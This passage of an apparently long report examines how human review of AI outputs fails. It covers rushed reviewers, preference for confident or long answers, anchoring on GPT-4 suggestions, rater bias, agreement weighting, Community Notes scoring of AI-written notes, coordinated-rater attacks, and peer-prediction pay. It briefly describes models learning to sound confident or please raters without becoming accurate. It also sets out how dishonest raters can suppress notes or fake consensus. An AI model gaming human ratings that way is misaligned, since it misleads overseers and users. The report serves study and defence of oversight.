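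These figures measure what workers report about their jobs, not how many errors they make. A union survey may also include a larger share of dissatisfied workers than a random sample would. The survey did not compare the accuracy of rushed and unrushed reviewers, so it does not test the union's plausible conclusion that poor conditions lead to riskier AI systems.

A contractor whom Bianet calls Victoria said that her client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her final two weeks. The scoring guides kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Her colleagues worried that a single badly rated task could get them removed from the project. Reviewers in that position have good reason to guess what the checker wants and go on to the next task.

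In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the essayist circe describes a friend who wrote and reviewed mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. He earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly. This is a second-hand account of one worker, but the incentives it describes are worrying. The model will also fail a problem whose answer key is wrong, and the reviewer who should catch the mistake earns half as much as the problem's author.

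Pay per task can have a similar effect. Suppose a review pays $10 and should take 15 minutes. A reviewer who skips the fact-checking and finishes in 10 minutes earns $60 an hour, while one who takes 20 minutes earns $30 an hour, or nothing if the client refuses to pay for reviews that run over.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the reasons ratings can fail to reflect what people value, because hurried reviewers rely on superficial features. It also warns that reviewers with the same values may interpret words like "helpful" and "harmless" differently, and that forcing an unsure reviewer to choose produces a rating that reflects no real preference. To avoid forced choices, it proposes an "unsure" option that reviewers can use without penalty. If many reviewers use it on the same item, the item or the instructions may be unclear.

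### Preference for confident and long answers

Even reviewers with enough time can misjudge an answer because of its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer in different styles, such as assertive or cautious. One group of crowd workers scored the quality of the answers from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

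The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for assertive answers. They also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. That alone does not prove bias, since a confident tone may be justified in a good answer, but the misjudged cautious answers are harder to explain without it. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. If the bias is real, a model trained on such scores could learn to sound more confident without becoming more accurate.

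These workers were careful. All of them had perfect approval ratings, and in a related test, they gave a lower score more than 97% of the time to an answer that belonged to a different question. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although putting a statement under the wrong question doesn't make it false. Their poor overall impression probably affected their judgment of the facts. A gold question that only tests attention would have let nearly all of these biased reviewers through.

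Later experiments found similar effects on people's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

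Expressions of doubt can be useful if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged puzzle moves from the accompanying messages. Hedged messages led people to accept fewer of the correct moves (73.7% instead of 79.0%) but made them better at telling correct moves from wrong ones.

The evidence on length is more mixed. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu et al., 2026) analysed 26,804 votes by more than 700 clinicians. Each clinician chose the better of two answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them, and separately scored the answers for harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. The winning answers were systematically longer, but the clinicians found a serious inaccuracy in about half of the long answers and about a quarter of the short ones. Harder questions may explain some of that difference,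 because models also failed more often on long case descriptions.

In 5,168 comparisons with complete ratings, the preferred answer scored worse than its rival on harmlessness 4.0% of the time and equal to it 42.0% of the time. When the scores were equal, the clinician had to choose on some other ground. Elhassan and colleagues take the combined 46.0% as evidence that preference is a poor guide to safety, but most of those cases were ties.

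A statistical model based on length, clarity and completeness fitted the votes slightly better (0.588) than one based on accuracy and harmlessness (0.551), on a scale where 0 means no better than chance. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but completeness also affects safety, since leaving out a deadline or drug warning can do harm. The results are better evidence that a single preference vote does not measure safety than that clinicians prefer dangerous answers.

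Other datasets show a smaller length effect. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and length alone could not reliably predict the choice. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studied votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare chatbots. It analysed length, formatting and language together and found that many of their associations with the vote overlapped. A preference for long answers may therefore partly be a preference for the headings and lists they often contain. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the site's data, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully before voting.

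An organiser can reduce the damage by asking about length and safety separately. The guide for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgments, includes a verbosity scale that accounts for how long an answer the question needs. Elhassan and colleagues go further and reverse a clinician's vote if they scored the answer they rejected higher on harmlessness or accuracy.

### Anchoring on an AI's suggestion

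Many organisers ask reviewers to check a label that an AI has already suggested, hoping to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccination, and chose from 20 theme labels for each one. Five people labelled every excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

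| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's score against the crowd's labels (text suggestions) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The score in the last row is F1, which combines how many of the model's labels the crowd shared and how many of the crowd's labels the model found. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical. GPT-4's labels stayed the same, so its higher score came entirely from the change in the crowd's answers. The workers also became more confident but not faster, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may explain some of the added time.

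The suggestions changed what the data seemed to show about the city. The crowd found 19 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data when it had text suggestions, but only four when it had no suggestions.

Some suggestions may have reminded workers of labels they had overlooked, and Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key to show how often this happened. But an organiser cannot learn whether GPT-4 agrees with human judgment by asking people who have just read GPT-4's answer. Agreement between the reviewers is also less informative, because all five saw the same suggestion. Reviewers failed basic comprehension checks about equally often with and without suggestions, so tests for carelessness would not reveal the problem. It is safer to record each reviewer's verdict before showing the suggestion, much as OpenAI's engineers formed their own opinions before they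 could read the automated analysis of SWE-bench Pro.

### How reviewers' backgrounds affect safety ratings

Some disagreement remains even when reviewers are careful and see no suggestions. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages, races and ethnicities. Each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label or finishing suspiciously fast. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.

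In-house safety experts also labelled every conversation. In 30% of all conversations, the experts saw a safety problem where the crowd's majority did not, while the reverse happened in only 4%. The researchers had aimed for roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations, and if half were unsafe by the experts' labels, the majority caught only about 40% of those, despite the size of the crowd. But the experts also wrote the raters' guidelines, which covered matters such as political opinions and brand endorsements, so some of the gap may reflect the company's policy rather than dangers that the crowd overlooked.

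*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found that race and ethnicity affected safety ratings only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm. Compared with White raters, South Asian women were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. An organiser who compared only racial groups, or only men and women, could miss both differences.

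Reviewers' beliefs can predict their ratings better than their demographic group does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 social media posts and answer questions about their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.574), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.441). Black participants rated these posts slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5, or about 0.3 standard deviations), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts.

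A second study by Sap and colleagues, with 173 people and 571 posts, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings for anti-Black posts. So balancing a panel by race would not balance it by belief. The result also shows why an organiser cannot give every sincere opinion equal weight. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong with a racist post may be honest, but a company that has promised to remove racist content still has to overrule that reviewer.

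Disagreement between reviewers can also depend on the wording of the question and the severity of the harm. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. Demographic groups differed less when they judged the harm to others. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave higher average harm scores than men on both kinds of question. *PluriHarms* (2026) had people rate how harmful prompts were and found the most disagreement on those of intermediate to fairly high severity. Reviewers with different backgrounds may therefore agree on how harmful bomb-making instructions are but disagree about a cruel joke.

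### How agreement-based weights silence a minority

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm. Weighting reviewers by how often they agree with others makes this worse, because those who notice harms that others miss also lose influence over later verdicts.

Suppose five reviewers judge 100 chatbot replies. Of these, 70 are acceptable, 10 are openly abusive, and 20 contain a slur from a dialect that only two of the reviewers know. All five judge the first two groups correctly, but only those two reviewers flag the replies with the slur. The organiser sends a reply to an expert if the reviewers who flag it hold at least 30% of the total weight. With equal weights, the two reviewers hold 40%, so the expert sees all 20 replies containing the slur.

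The organiser now weights each reviewer by $\ln\frac{c+1}{w+1}$, the formula from the section on voting, where $c$ is the number of times the reviewer agreed with the majority and $w$ is the number of times they disagreed. For comparison, the table includes someone who passes every reply without reading it.

| Reviewer | Replies flagged | Agreement with the majority | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three who do not know the slur | 10 | 100% | 4.62 |
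| Someone who passes everything unread | 0 | 90% | 2.11 |
| Each of the two who know the slur | 30 | 80% | 1.35 |

The two reviewers who made no mistakes now have 2.70 of the panel's total weight of 16.55, or about 16%. When the slur appears again, their flags no longer reach the threshold, so the expert never sees it. Weights directly proportional to agreement would leave them with 35%. But under either system, they rank below a reviewer who reads nothing, and a platform that required 85% agreement would remove them while keeping that reviewer.

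Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found much the same problem in real data. They used DICES and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers because both datasets include the people the original researchers had identified as careless. They ranked everyone by agreement (Cohen's kappa) and by two other established scores, then removed the lowest scorers.

On DICES, filtering raters by kappa or one of the other scores helped if it removed no more than about 4% of them, although 15% were careless. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. As the methods removed more people, they increasingly excluded honest dissenters, and the average ratings moved away from those of the honest participants.

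Most careless raters had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than choose at random. In DICES this is partly true by definition, since giving every conversation the same label was one of the signs of carelessness. Still, checking only for agreement with the majority would miss raters who always give the most common answer.

Reviewers can also be selected for agreement before they start work. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI chose data labellers partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. That would exclude people who misunderstood the task, but also people who understood it and disagreed.

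### When dissent is only noise

An organiser cannot keep every dissenting vote, because some don't reflect a reviewer's opinion. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience, from noise, which comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and other mistakes. An organiser who mistakes noise for signal may count a misclick as a minority opinion. With the 19 careless raters still in DICES, 15% of the crowd could have voted a conversation "unsafe" without anyone having a considered objection to it.

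Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work. In their checks, they compared each rater's speed with the median of 120 seconds per conversation. Checking speed avoids punishing dissent, but it works poorly under a tight time limit because careful reviewers have to rush too.

Written reasons provide a better test because the organiser can check them. If a reviewer explains that a phrase is a slur in her dialect, the organiser can ask other speakers of that dialect. The organiser can also show her the same reply again some weeks later. If her verdict changes for no reason, it was probably noise, but a consistent verdict may reflect either a considered view or a stable bias.

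### Keeping more than one verdict

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to publish every rating, as DICES does, not just the majority verdict. Readers can then tell a reply that 5% of raters consider unsafe from one that 45% do, although both would pass a majority vote.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, propose a method that removes some of the noise while keeping differences between groups. Like the Dawid-Skene model, it estimates verdicts and reviewers' reliability together, but it allows each group its own true verdict on an item. Reviewer $j$ gives her group's verdict $T_{ik}$ on item $i$ with probability $\theta_j$, and otherwise picks an answer according to her own habits $\xi_j$. The probability that she gives answer $a$ is therefore

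$$P(a) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}]$ is 1 if $a$ is her group's verdict and 0 if it is not. A reviewer who disagrees with the majority but agrees with her own group can then keep a high reliability score.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, with 80% of reviewers in one group and 20% in the other. Its estimates of reviewers' reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes a single verdict. It also recovered most of the minority's verdicts, which the older methods increasingly missed as the groups disagreed more often. But everyone in a simulated group shared one opinion, as the model assumes, and the DICES results show that real groups are less uniform.

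Each simulated item had only five ratings. With a 20% minority, about a third of randomly chosen panels of five include nobody from that group (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). NUTMEG then has to infer the minority's verdict from other items, and no statistical method can recover an objection that nobody had the chance to make. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* therefore recommends more raters per item, even if each person rates fewer items.

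A rule for combining several groups' verdicts can produce many false alarms if it protects every minority. Suppose an organiser recruits five reviewers from each of five groups and sends a reply to an expert if at least two people in any one group flag it. If each reviewer independently flags 10% of sound replies by mistake, a given group triggers the rule on 8.1% of them, and at least one of the five groups does so on about 35%. With 20 reviewers in each group and the same 40% threshold, the share of sound replies sent to an expert falls to about 0.2%, but every reply then needs 100 reviews instead of 25.

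## Requiring agreement across opposed groups: Community Notes

On Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers, called raters, judge whether each note is helpful. X displays a note under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a consensus rule known as bridging. A rule that lets any one group raise an alarm catches more flaws, but it also flags many sound items.

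The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on what was then Twitter. By June 2025, 1.15 million people had submitted 133 million ratings of 1.87 million notes. X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to submit notes. Human volunteers rate these notes under the same rules as human-written ones, which makes Community Notes a large crowd check on AI output.

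### How the model separates helpfulness from viewpoint

A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The model, as Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, set it out, predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives note $n$ by adding four terms:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

The general mean $\mu$ is the same for every rating. The rater's leniency $i_u$ is high for someone who calls most notes helpful. The note's helpfulness $i_n$ is the part of its ratings that the other terms do not explain. The last term multiplies the rater's position $f_u$ by the note's position $f_n$ on a single scale of viewpoints. This product raises the predicted rating when both positions are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

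X doesn't ask raters about their politics. The algorithm infers the positions from who likes which notes, and in practice they line up closely with left and right, according to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. It chooses all the terms together by minimising

$$\sum e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2+i_n^2+i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2+f_u^2),$$

where $e_{un}$ is the difference between the actual and the predicted rating. The first part adds up the squared errors, and the rest penalises large terms. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. When either could explain a note's popularity, the model therefore tends to credit viewpoint. The basic condition for displaying a note is a helpfulness term above 0.40, with a position between −0.5 and 0.5.

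Suppose 20 people rate two notes. Sixteen lean left, with a position of −1, and four lean right, with a position of +1. Everyone has a leniency of zero, and the general mean is 0.17, the value the algorithm finds in X's full data. All 16 left-leaning raters like the first note, and all four on the right reject it. If the predictions match each side's average rating, then

$$0.17 + i_n - f_n = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.17 + i_n + f_n = 0.$$

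Adding the two equations gives a helpfulness of 0.33, and subtracting them gives a position of −0.5. Three quarters of each side rate the second note "helpful".

| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 16 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 80% | 75% |
| Position of the note | −0.5 | 0 |
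| Helpfulness of the note | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Verdict | Not displayed | Displayed |

The first note fails even though it has more supporters. With 1,600 supporters on the left instead of 16, its helpfulness would still be about 0.33, because the model attributes their support to their viewpoint. The model also adjusts for leniency. If every rater had a leniency of 0.1, both notes' helpfulness would fall by 0.1, and the second would still pass.

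This calculation leaves out the penalties, which hardly change the result here but matter more in the full system. Li and Bakker point out that a note with few ratings has less evidence to outweigh the penalty, so it scores lower than an equally good note with many ratings.

### Which raters count

The algorithm scores notes twice, and in the second round it uses only ratings from people with a good enough record. An undated version of X's guide, Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, gives the formula for that record as

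$$\frac{s-10h}{t},$$

where $t$ is the number of valid ratings a person has made and $s$ is the number that matched the note's final verdict. The penalty $h$ counts notes that she rated helpful although other raters strongly agreed that they were harassment or abuse. Her score must be at least 0.66, and she needs at least ten ratings in total. A rater who matched the verdict on 21 of 30 valid ratings scores 0.70 and stays in. If she also endorsed one abusive note, her score falls to 0.37 and the second round ignores her.

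A rating is valid only if the rater made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and, for newer notes, before the note received its first verdict. This stops people from building a reputation by copying the known results of old notes.

Raters who write notes must also have at least five notes judged helpful for every one judged not helpful, and their notes' average score must be at least 0.05. New contributors first have to earn the right to write notes. Twitter announced in 2022 that they would start with a rating score of zero and could write notes once it reached five. Contributors who repeatedly wrote unhelpful notes could temporarily lose that right.

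This reputation measures agreement with the crowd's verdict, so it has the same circularity as other agreement scores. Dissenters have some protection, because ratings count only if the note eventually receives a verdict. When two camps are deadlocked, neither side's raters lose reputation. However, most notes never receive a verdict, so the score reflects performance only on the minority of cases that the crowd found clear enough to settle.

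### AI-written notes under human review

An AI writer has to pass an automated entry test before raters see its notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe three checks on the writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. For the third check, a model trained on past ratings predicts whether raters will think the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. These checks can remove spam and rants, but they do not establish whether a note is true. Of the 65 accounts that started the test, 32 later published notes for rating.

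After that, the ratings determine how many notes an AI writer can submit. Its hit rate is the number of notes judged helpful minus the number judged not helpful, divided by all its recent notes, leaving out undecided ones with fewer than ten ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers don't have this quota. In a comparable set of human-written notes, 10.4% are judged helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a hit rate of about 1.4%.

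The most productive AI writer comes from X's own Community Notes team at SpaceXAI. In June 2026, this Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X displayed, and used only 22% of the ratings. Miller and colleagues belong to that team, so they are reporting on their own product. A study of earlier data by a US think tank, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, also found that AI notes did well with raters. It covers September 2025 to March 2026 and compares 31,464 AI notes with about 392,000 human ones:

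| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Judged helpful and displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Judged not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Still needing more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| Judged helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

The comparison probably favors the AI writers somewhat, because X gives them lists of posts on which users have already asked for a note or shown suspicion, while people can write about anything. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, which removed much of this advantage. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

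Timing may explain that reversal. The AI writer could not start until enough users had flagged a post, and its notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, with an average helpfulness of 0.21 versus 0.18 for human notes. Left-leaning and neutral raters scored AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

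Raters' main complaint was that AI notes were unnecessary. On the same posts, they gave this reason in 36.6% of unfavourable or lukewarm ratings of AI notes and in 25.7% of such ratings of human notes. R Street Institute describes a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. Raters said AI notes had better sources and less biased language than human notes. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often, in 24.0% and 22.6% of unfavourable or lukewarm ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures measure what raters thought of the notes, so they cannot show how many errors raters missed.

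That matters more as the AI writers learn from the ratings. SpaceXAI trained one of the Community Writer's two models on what people had previously found helpful. A writer trained this way should get better at pleasing both sides, but it will become more accurate only to the extent that raters can recognise accuracy. Another model predicts each note's verdict as ratings arrive and can withdraw the note after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a correct note that its first few readers dislike may disappear before anyone else sees it.

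A few AI systems now write much of what the crowd reviews. Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, an Indicator headline put the share written by eight AI bots at 50%. If one of these systems misreads a type of video, it can repeat the mistake in hundreds of notes a day, spreading it faster than a human writer could.

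Supernotes (2025), by De and colleagues, uses AI to combine several proposed notes into one that should appeal to a wider range of raters. Its developers tested it on recruited participants rather than on X, as Miller and colleagues point out, so the results do not show how it would do with volunteers who choose what to rate.

X has since tried collaborative notes, which an AI system revises in response to feedback. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), only 1.8% of these reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. They also attracted fewer raters, with a median of five, which may explain much of the poor result because a note needs about ten ratings to pass. About three quarters of the posts with a collaborative note had no other note, so the feature did reach posts that other writers had not covered.

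### Accurate notes that arrive late or never

The notes X displays seem to be mostly accurate, at least on Covid-19 vaccines, the topic researchers have checked most directly. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and others that judged 97% of a sample of vaccine notes entirely accurate. The figure may be lower for breaking news, because vaccines have an extensive medical literature to check against. Miller and colleagues also cite a study that found that reposts fell 46% after a note appeared.

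But most notes never appear. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in data up to January 2025, only 7.9% of notes had helpful status, 4.0% had been judged not helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings, even though raters marked notes as helpful in 59.7% of all ratings. Truong and colleagues cite an estimate that for 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes, X never displayed those notes.

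A note can stay undecided because too few people rate it or because the opposed camps don't agree on it. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, and many of the others had enough ratings but lacked agreement. R Street Institute estimates that if enough people rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, about 6,193 more would pass. The estimate assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that received a verdict. The true number is probably lower, because raters choose what to rate and may well skip notes that are trivial or hard to follow.

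Even successful notes can come too late. In R Street Institute's data, the median time from writing a human note to its first verdict was 6.3 hours, but the average was over 20 because some notes took days. During the 2024 hurricanes Helene and Milton, ISD, a research organisation that studies online disinformation, sampled false claims with high engagement. Only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. By then, many people had presumably read the claims and acted on them.

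AI writers have eased this shortage. X displayed 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before it admitted AI writers. In June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues interpret this as people seeing a good AI note and choosing not to write their own, but perhaps nobody would have written one anyway.

### What dishonest raters can do

Nobody knows how helpful real notes truly are, so Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters whose qualities they set, ran X's published algorithm on the simulated ratings, and counted its mistakes. In a small test, 2,000 honest raters each judged all 2,000 notes. The algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

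The main simulations were more realistic, with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings distributed as on X, so the average rater judged fewer than 1% of the notes. Although every rater was honest, the algorithm usually withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes. It withheld more than 80% if raters differed widely in leniency. If the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. Results improved when raters tended to judge notes from the other side, which fits the idea behind bridging.

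Truong and colleagues then added two kinds of dishonest raters. Indiscriminate raters voted down any note good enough to publish. When they made up about 12% of raters and always behaved this way, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Coordinated raters voted down only helpful notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed every note they targeted without affecting notes from the other side. In more polarised crowds, or when raters favoured notes from one camp, as few as 5% of raters could suppress at least 90% of the targeted notes.

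The system fails so abruptly because of its reputation filter. The filter removes raters who match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time, which catches most dishonest raters while they are rare. Once there are enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings match those verdicts and they no longer look unreliable.

These percentages show a weakness in the design, but they don't estimate how easily someone could take over Community Notes on X. Dishonest raters in the simulation always know which notes deserve to be published, while real ones would sometimes misjudge them. An attacker would also need about 230,000 raters to make up 20% of the people in X's data. A smaller review system is more exposed, since 20% of a 50-person panel is only ten people. Its organiser could look for a sudden fall in verdicts favouring one side. In the simulation, the
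published share of targeted notes fell from about 20% to 1%, but the algorithm also became less accurate at estimating which side a note belonged to, which could make such a fall harder to detect.

Selvam and colleagues found in July 2026 that coordinated accounts could also push some lower-quality notes over the threshold by faking agreement between opposed groups. X's defences include detecting groups of accounts that rate together, predicting whether a verdict is likely to flip, and holding back provisionally helpful notes while more ratings come in. X has also added protections against fake agreement. These defences make the simulated failures less likely on X, but by an unknown amount. The researchers, four of whom work on Community Notes at xAI, did not measure how well the complete system resists an attack.

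### Technical questions and the choice of opposing sides

Bridging corrects for mistakes that only one side makes, but not for errors both sides share, and political opponents can easily have the same gaps in technical knowledge. Raters who cannot tell a generated video from a real one, whatever their politics, have little basis for judging a note about manipulated media. AI writers marked 39.4% of their notes as concerning manipulated media, compared with 13.3% for human writers.

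Suppose 20 people, ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning, rate a chatbot's answer about a drug dose. The answer contains a dangerous mistake, but only the four pharmacists among them, two on each side, notice it. Both sides therefore give the answer an average rating of 0.8. With the same general mean of 0.17 and leniency of zero as before, its helpfulness is 0.63, so it passes easily and the pharmacists' objections look like random noise.

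The result changes if the model places the pharmacists at one end of its scale and everyone else at the other. The ratings then have the same pattern as the first note in the earlier example, with 16 people in favour on one side and four against on the other, so the answer's helpfulness is 0.33 and it fails. An organiser cannot count on getting this scale, because the algorithm finds whatever division best explains the ratings. That division might be expertise in a crowd that grades mostly medical answers, but in a mixed crowd it could as easily be politics or a preference for long replies. X's system uses only one such scale, so if the scale captured politics, it would not capture expertise separately.

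An organiser could instead define the sides in advance and require approval from both, such as pharmacists and ordinary users. This would need enough pharmacists to judge every medical item, and the same kind of reviewer shortage leaves most Community Notes undecided. It would also catch only the flaws that the chosen experts can recognise. Dividing the developers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified into political camps would not have revealed the flawed tests that they all missed.

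Bridging suits questions on which the main risk is partisanship. When reviewers judge whether a chatbot's summary of an abortion law is fair, for example, broad acceptance is a large part of what the organiser wants to measure. There is some evidence that AI systems can meet this standard. In R Street Institute's data, 15.8% of AI notes on political topics passed, compared with 5.7% of human notes.

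For safety review, the organiser must also decide which verdict requires agreement. If both sides must approve a reply before release, either side can block a reply that only it recognises as dangerous. If blocking a reply instead requires both sides to agree that it is dangerous, the two reviewers who recognised the dialect slur in the previous section would again be ignored. Community Notes uses the second arrangement, leaving a misleading post without a note until both sides agree. That is defensible for public debate, where a wrong correction can damage trust in all the others, but it would be a poor default for a model that might give out information about lethal doses.

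## Paying for honest reviews when the answer is unknown

Community Notes relies on volunteers, but most people who review AI outputs are paid. A reviewer who receives a fixed fee per item earns the same whether or not she reads it. Tying her pay to gold questions would be expensive, so the organiser may instead pay reviewers for agreeing with each other. Under that scheme, a reviewer can lose money by reporting a flaw when flaws are rare.

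### Why paying for agreement discourages reports of rare flaws

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two people when they give the same answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored points if their labels matched. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to answer "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

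The same thing happens with flaws. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are flawed, and each reviewer independently catches 70% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound replies. A reviewer who thinks she has found a flaw should allow for the false alarms:

$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{she sees a flaw}) = \frac{0.05\times 0.70}{0.05\times 0.70 + 0.95\times 0.05} = 42\%.$$

A second reviewer will flag the same reply if he catches a real flaw or mistakes a sound reply for a flawed one. The chance of this is 0.42 × 0.70 + 0.58 × 0.05, or about a third. If the organiser pays $1 for agreement, the first reviewer earns about 33 cents on average by flagging the reply and about 67 cents by passing it. With these catch and false-alarm rates, an honest flag would pay better only if at least 14% of replies were flawed.

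She would earn even more by passing every reply without reading it, because she would agree with an honest colleague on 91.75% of replies, up from 88.9% if she reviewed honestly. If both reviewers passed everything, they would always agree.

### Paying for agreement above the base rate

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a reviewer against other reviewers' reports using more than simple agreement. One version pays only for agreement beyond what would be expected by chance, given how often reviewers give each verdict. In this example, reviewers flag 8.25% of all replies. The organiser pays $1 if the reviewer's verdict matches the other reviewer's, then subtracts 8.25 cents if she flagged the reply or 91.75 cents if she passed it.

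| What she noticed | Her verdict | Chance that a colleague agrees | Deduction | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw | Flag | 32.6% | 8.25 cents | +24 cents |
| A flaw | Pass | 67.4% | 91.75 cents | −24 cents |
| No flaw | Pass | 93.9% | 91.75 cents | +2 cents |
| No flaw | Flag | 6.1% | 8.25 cents | −2 cents |

The honest verdict now pays better in both situations. A colleague is still more likely to pass the reply than to flag it, but he is four times as likely to flag it as to flag a randomly chosen reply.

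Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer can earn more by changing only her own behaviour, but it is not the only one. If the organiser fixes the deductions in advance and all the reviewers flag everything, each earns almost 92 cents per reply, compared with an average of 4 cents for honest work. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the verdicts no longer depend on the replies.

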